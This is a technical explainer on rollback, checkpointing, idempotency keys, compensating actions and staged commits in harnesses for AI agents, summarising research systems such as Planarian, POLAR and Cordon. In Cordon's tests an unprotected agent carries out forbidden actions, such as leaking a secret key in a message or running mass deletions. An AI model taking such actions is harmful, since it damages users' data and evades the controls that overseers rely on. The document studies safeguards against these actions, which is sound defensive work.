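DeltaBox stores files in layers. At a checkpoint, it makes the current layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. If the agent then edits `ledger.csv`, the changed blocks go into the new layer and the old ones stay unchanged underneath. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the checkpoint's layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process, which shares its memory with the running process until one of them writes to it. To restore the process, DeltaBox starts a new one from the frozen copy.

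Frozen copies accumulate, and without any limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can delete copies that the search can no longer reach and skip checkpoints after read-only commands.

The same technique lets a harness fork an environment, which means starting several independent copies from one point. The invoice agent could try three ways of reading the dates in three copies of the folder, keep the copy whose results pass a check and delete the other two. DeltaBox can make up to 64 copies at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Forking also helps with reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts at each task.

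DeltaBox uses a Linux kernel module, which many companies don't allow on shared computers. Guo and colleagues built TimeTravelContainer on gVisor's substitute kernel instead, so it needs neither a kernel module nor administrator rights. They tested it with chip-design programs, which start slowly and hold gigabytes of data in memory. Copying a session of one program took 86.5 seconds by saving and reloading it, but 1.03 seconds by forking it.

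Immediately after a fork, six copies of a large design used 72% less memory than six separate sessions. The saving fell to 34% once each copy had done some work, and the lowest in any test was 24%. In another program, ten rounds of design checks on the largest chip took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7, though small designs ran only about twice as fast. The researchers replayed fixed sequences of commands without a model, so the results leave out the model's response time and don't show whether an agent with more copies finds better designs.

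*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself decide when to go back to an earlier state. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying scored 15 times as much in 100 steps as one that had to start over. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Rollback accounts for only part of the gain, because taking snapshots changed the timing of the games, and an agent that took snapshots but couldn't use them also beat one that took none. On system-administration tasks, a checkpoint after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

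### The agent's own history after a rollback

Suppose the agent marks invoice 1010 by mistake and the harness restores the ledger. The context still contains a result showing that row 1010 is marked, which is no longer true. If the harness also rolls back the context, the model has no record of the mistake and may repeat it.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores both the environment and the history, but keeps a separate memory of what the agent learned. This memory contains facts about the environment, the milestones of earlier attempts and the reason the last one failed, but nothing about the current state. In the invoice job, it would keep "the ledger has a space after each comma" but not "row 1010 is marked". The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks of long tasks. Planarian takes a simpler approach,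 leaving the whole context in place and adding a note that a rollback has happened, with a description of the restored state.

Such work is still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found much more research on storing and retrieving that state than on recovering it.

A rollback can make a note about a row in the ledger false, but a list of emails already sent stays true, so the two need different treatment.

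### Why rollback stops at the mail server

Wu and colleagues describe this formally. Let *S* be the state that a checkpoint covers and *W* the state of the outside world. If the harness saves a checkpoint at time *c* and restores it at a later time *r*, the agent resumes from

(*S*<sub>*c*</sub>, *W*<sub>*r*</sub>)

and not from (*S*<sub>*c*</sub>, *W*<sub>*c*</sub>). A reminder sent between the two times is part of *W*<sub>*r*</sub>, but *S*<sub>*c*</sub> contains no trace of it. The customer has the email, and the restored agent has every reason to send it.

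*W* also changes without the agent, for example when a customer pays after the checkpoint. Vague wording in the saved state makes this worse. Wu and colleagues found that saved states contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside conditions, most often the word "now". "Overdue as of now" means something different on 5 December than it did on 1 December, so the agent should write down the date.

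### Sending the same email twice

A duplicate doesn't require a rollback. It can happen whenever a reply gets lost:

| Event | What the harness knows | Reminders the customer has |
|---|---|---|
| The harness requests a reminder for invoice 1001 | No reply yet | 0 |
| The mail service sends it | No reply yet | 1 |
| The connection drops before the confirmation arrives | The request timed out | 1 |
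| The agent tries again | The reminder was sent | 2 |

At the third step, a lost request and a lost confirmation produce the same timeout, so the harness can't distinguish them. Retrying could send the email twice, but without a retry it might never be sent.

An idempotency key solves this problem if the mail service supports it. The key is a label that identifies the intended action, and the harness sends it with every attempt:

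```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "input": {"address": "accounts@customer.example",
           "message": "Invoice 1001 is overdue ...",
           "idempotency_key": "reminder-1001-2026-12"}}
```

When the service accepts the first request, it stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without sending the message again. The service must store the key and accept the message in a single step, because if it crashed between the two, a retry could send a duplicate.

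The key also has to stay the same across attempts, so a new random key for each try gives no protection. A key calculated from the message's text can also fail, because the model may word the reminder differently the second time. Such differences are common. In 68% of the runs by Wu and colleagues, repeating the steps that followed a checkpoint changed the result in a way that mattered to the task. A key that the harness builds from the invoice number and the month, as in the example, is safer. If the service doesn't support keys, the agent can check the sent mail folder before it retries, although a message still on its way may not appear there.

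Restoring an old checkpoint can cause the same duplication. Wu and colleagues tested an invoice-payment workflow in LangGraph in which a single step submits a payment and then fetches the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when the whole step has finished. If the receipt request fails, the workflow resumes from the previous checkpoint, which records the user's approval but not the payment, and pays again. The payment service accepted the second payment, although the user had approved only one, because the two requests shared no stable key.

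Saving the checkpoint earlier doesn't solve this, because a failure can still occur between the action and the recording of it. If the agent acts first, it may repeat the action after the failure. If it records the action first, the record may list a payment that was never made. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to outside resources, and forced a failure between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record did. Since they caused every failure on purpose, these figures don't show how often this happens in practice. In their 1,735 ordinary runs, a rollback removed the record of a lasting external effect in only 2.3%, mainly because few of those tasks used an outside service.

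### Compensating actions and sagas

When an agent can't restore an outside system, it can sometimes take a second action that reverses the first. Database researchers call this a compensating action. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long job divided into steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, with a compensating action *C*<sub>*i*</sub> for each step *T*<sub>*i*</sub>. If the job fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

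*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *T*<sub>*k*</sub>, *C*<sub>*k*</sub>, ..., *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

For an invoice in the online accounting system, the pairs might be:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the invoice as overdue | Mark it as unpaid | An entry in the change log |
| Add a late fee | Issue a credit for the fee | Two entries on the customer's statement |
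| Send a reminder | Send an apology | Two emails and an annoyed customer |

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this pattern to workflows with several agents and pairs each operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it constructs the workflow. *POLAR* also describes STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services and divides each repair into short transactions. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses each transaction based on a severity score.

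Planarian does this for databases automatically. A proxy between the agent and the database turns each change into three operations: save the old rows, make the change, and record which rows it affected. The database carries out all three or none. To roll back, the proxy undoes the changes in its log, newest first. On 50 database tasks, restoring both the sandbox and the database added 3% to the total time.

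This depends on nobody else changing the same data. If a bookkeeper corrects invoice 1001 after the agent has edited it, putting back the old row could erase the correction. Planarian assumes that other users don't touch the agent's data. The researchers tested its handling of remote data only on PostgreSQL, a common database system. Planarian also rejects any request that it can't compensate, so an agent limited to the requests it accepts couldn't send a reminder.

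Compensation, such as a refund, is a new action that may make up for only part of the original action's effects. If the agent pays a supplier $1,000 twice and the supplier returns the second payment, the company has its money back. But it was $1,000 short in the meantime, the bank may have charged a fee, and another payment may have failed for lack of funds.

POLAR gives each action a score for how well an agent could reverse it. Exact reversal scores up to 1, an action without a reversal scores 0, and compensation at a loss falls in between, with

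φ = *w*(1 − *l*)

where *w* is the confidence of the person who wrote the rule and *l* is the share lost, for example through a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. In the tests, POLAR blocked any action below 0.80. With full confidence and a loss of 0.3, a refundable payment would score 0.7, so POLAR would block it.

Blocking everything that an agent can't undo is a poor general policy, because many jobs consist of such actions. A check that rejects every email, for example, would also stop the invoice job. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three industries. For airlines, the average score for completed tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with four of the models, but overall it rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and industry. The strongest model's score in retail fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measure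 completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the benefit.

### Holding actions back until the end

Delaying an action avoids the need to undo it. Some mail programs, for example, hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send". *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that delays all of a task's effects until it can check them together. The system treats the task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

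In Cordon, the invoice job would go like this:

1. The agent edits the ledger in a shadow copy. When it reads the file again, it gets the edited version, but the real ledger stays the same.
2. Each call to `send_email` places a message in a queue, called the outbox, with its recipient, an idempotency key and its status.
3. Cordon records which results the agent used for each change and each message.
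4. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the edits and the messages together against its rules, and asks for approval where a rule requires it.
5. If everything passes, Cordon commits the transaction by updating the real ledger and releasing the emails. Otherwise, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the queue.

The paper states the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>*t*</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

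*C*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of external effects, *W* is the set of files the agent has written, and *D* is the set of files it has deleted. The symbol ∧ means "and". Cordon may commit only if the whole task satisfies the constraints, every external effect is still in the queue, and Cordon can still restore every changed or deleted file.

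Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to coworkers. Each step looks normal, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon's records link the message to the logs. Cordon can also count the files that a cleanup command is about to delete and stop the deletion if there are too many, even if the agent has permission to delete each one.

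Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Versions of existing checks stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers wrote both the workflows and the programs that stood in for the existing checks, and they chose risks that become visible only across several steps. The result shows that Cordon works on the problem it was built for, but not that it would catch every harmful task or that a well-configured commercial product would catch only 14 in 45.

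Cordon also needs suitable rules. The rules tested covered risks such as leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. None of them would detect a reminder addressed to a customer who has already paid, so the company would have to add that check itself.

In 15 trials with failures set up in advance, Cordon's rollback alone took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Repeating the failed step, undoing it and checking that work could continue took 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for two common Git commands. However, the Git commands left a median of 73 differences behind, partly because Git ignores files that nobody has added to it, and work could not continue after them in any trial. Cordon passed all 15 trials, while Git passed 12 with an extra cleanup command. Git failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully restore.

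Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, which is within the usual variation. When a reviewer approved everything in the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. These workflows needed an average of one approval per task, far fewer than if the agent had asked before each command.

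Cordon's guarantees apply only to actions it can observe. If it can't determine a plugin's effects, it either rejects the plugin or records that the action went outside its control. It also can't recall an email after releasing it. If the system crashes after releasing a message but before the confirmation arrives, Cordon resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, someone has to find out what happened.

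### When the next step needs a real reply

An outbox works well for the four reminders because the agent doesn't need an answer to finish the job. Suppose instead that the employee asks it to offer instalments to one customer and then enter the schedule the customer chooses. The agent can't learn the customer's choice while the offer is still in the outbox. Chen and colleagues don't discuss tasks like this.

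The harness can sometimes return a placeholder instead of the real reply. If the agent creates a customer record and then attaches an invoice to it, the harness can return a temporary customer number and replace it with the real one when it releases both requests. This works only if the agent passes the reply along without making a decision based on it.

Queuing changes to an online system can also lead the agent to repeat them. If Cordon holds back the request to mark invoice 1001 as overdue and the agent then reads the invoice, the accounting system still returns "unpaid". The agent may treat the request as failed and submit it again. Cordon's shadow copy prevents this for files, but for an online service the harness would have to simulate the change, which requires knowing in detail how that service works.

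Some services let customers reserve something before confirming it. A hotel can hold a room for a day, and a card company can set money aside without transferring it. The agent then learns the actual availability and price, and can still cancel. Railway similarly gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion.

For the instalment offer, the harness has to split the job into two transactions. It can check and commit the ledger changes, send the offer with an idempotency key, and save a checkpoint that records the offer as sent. The customer's reply then starts the second transaction. If something goes wrong later, the harness can return to the new checkpoint, but an earlier one would lack the record of the offer.

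The agent should also send the emails last. If it first checks all four addresses, calculates the fees and edits the ledger, most errors, such as the missing address that stopped the earlier script halfway, will appear while it can still undo everything. It should still reread the payments just before the emails leave the queue.
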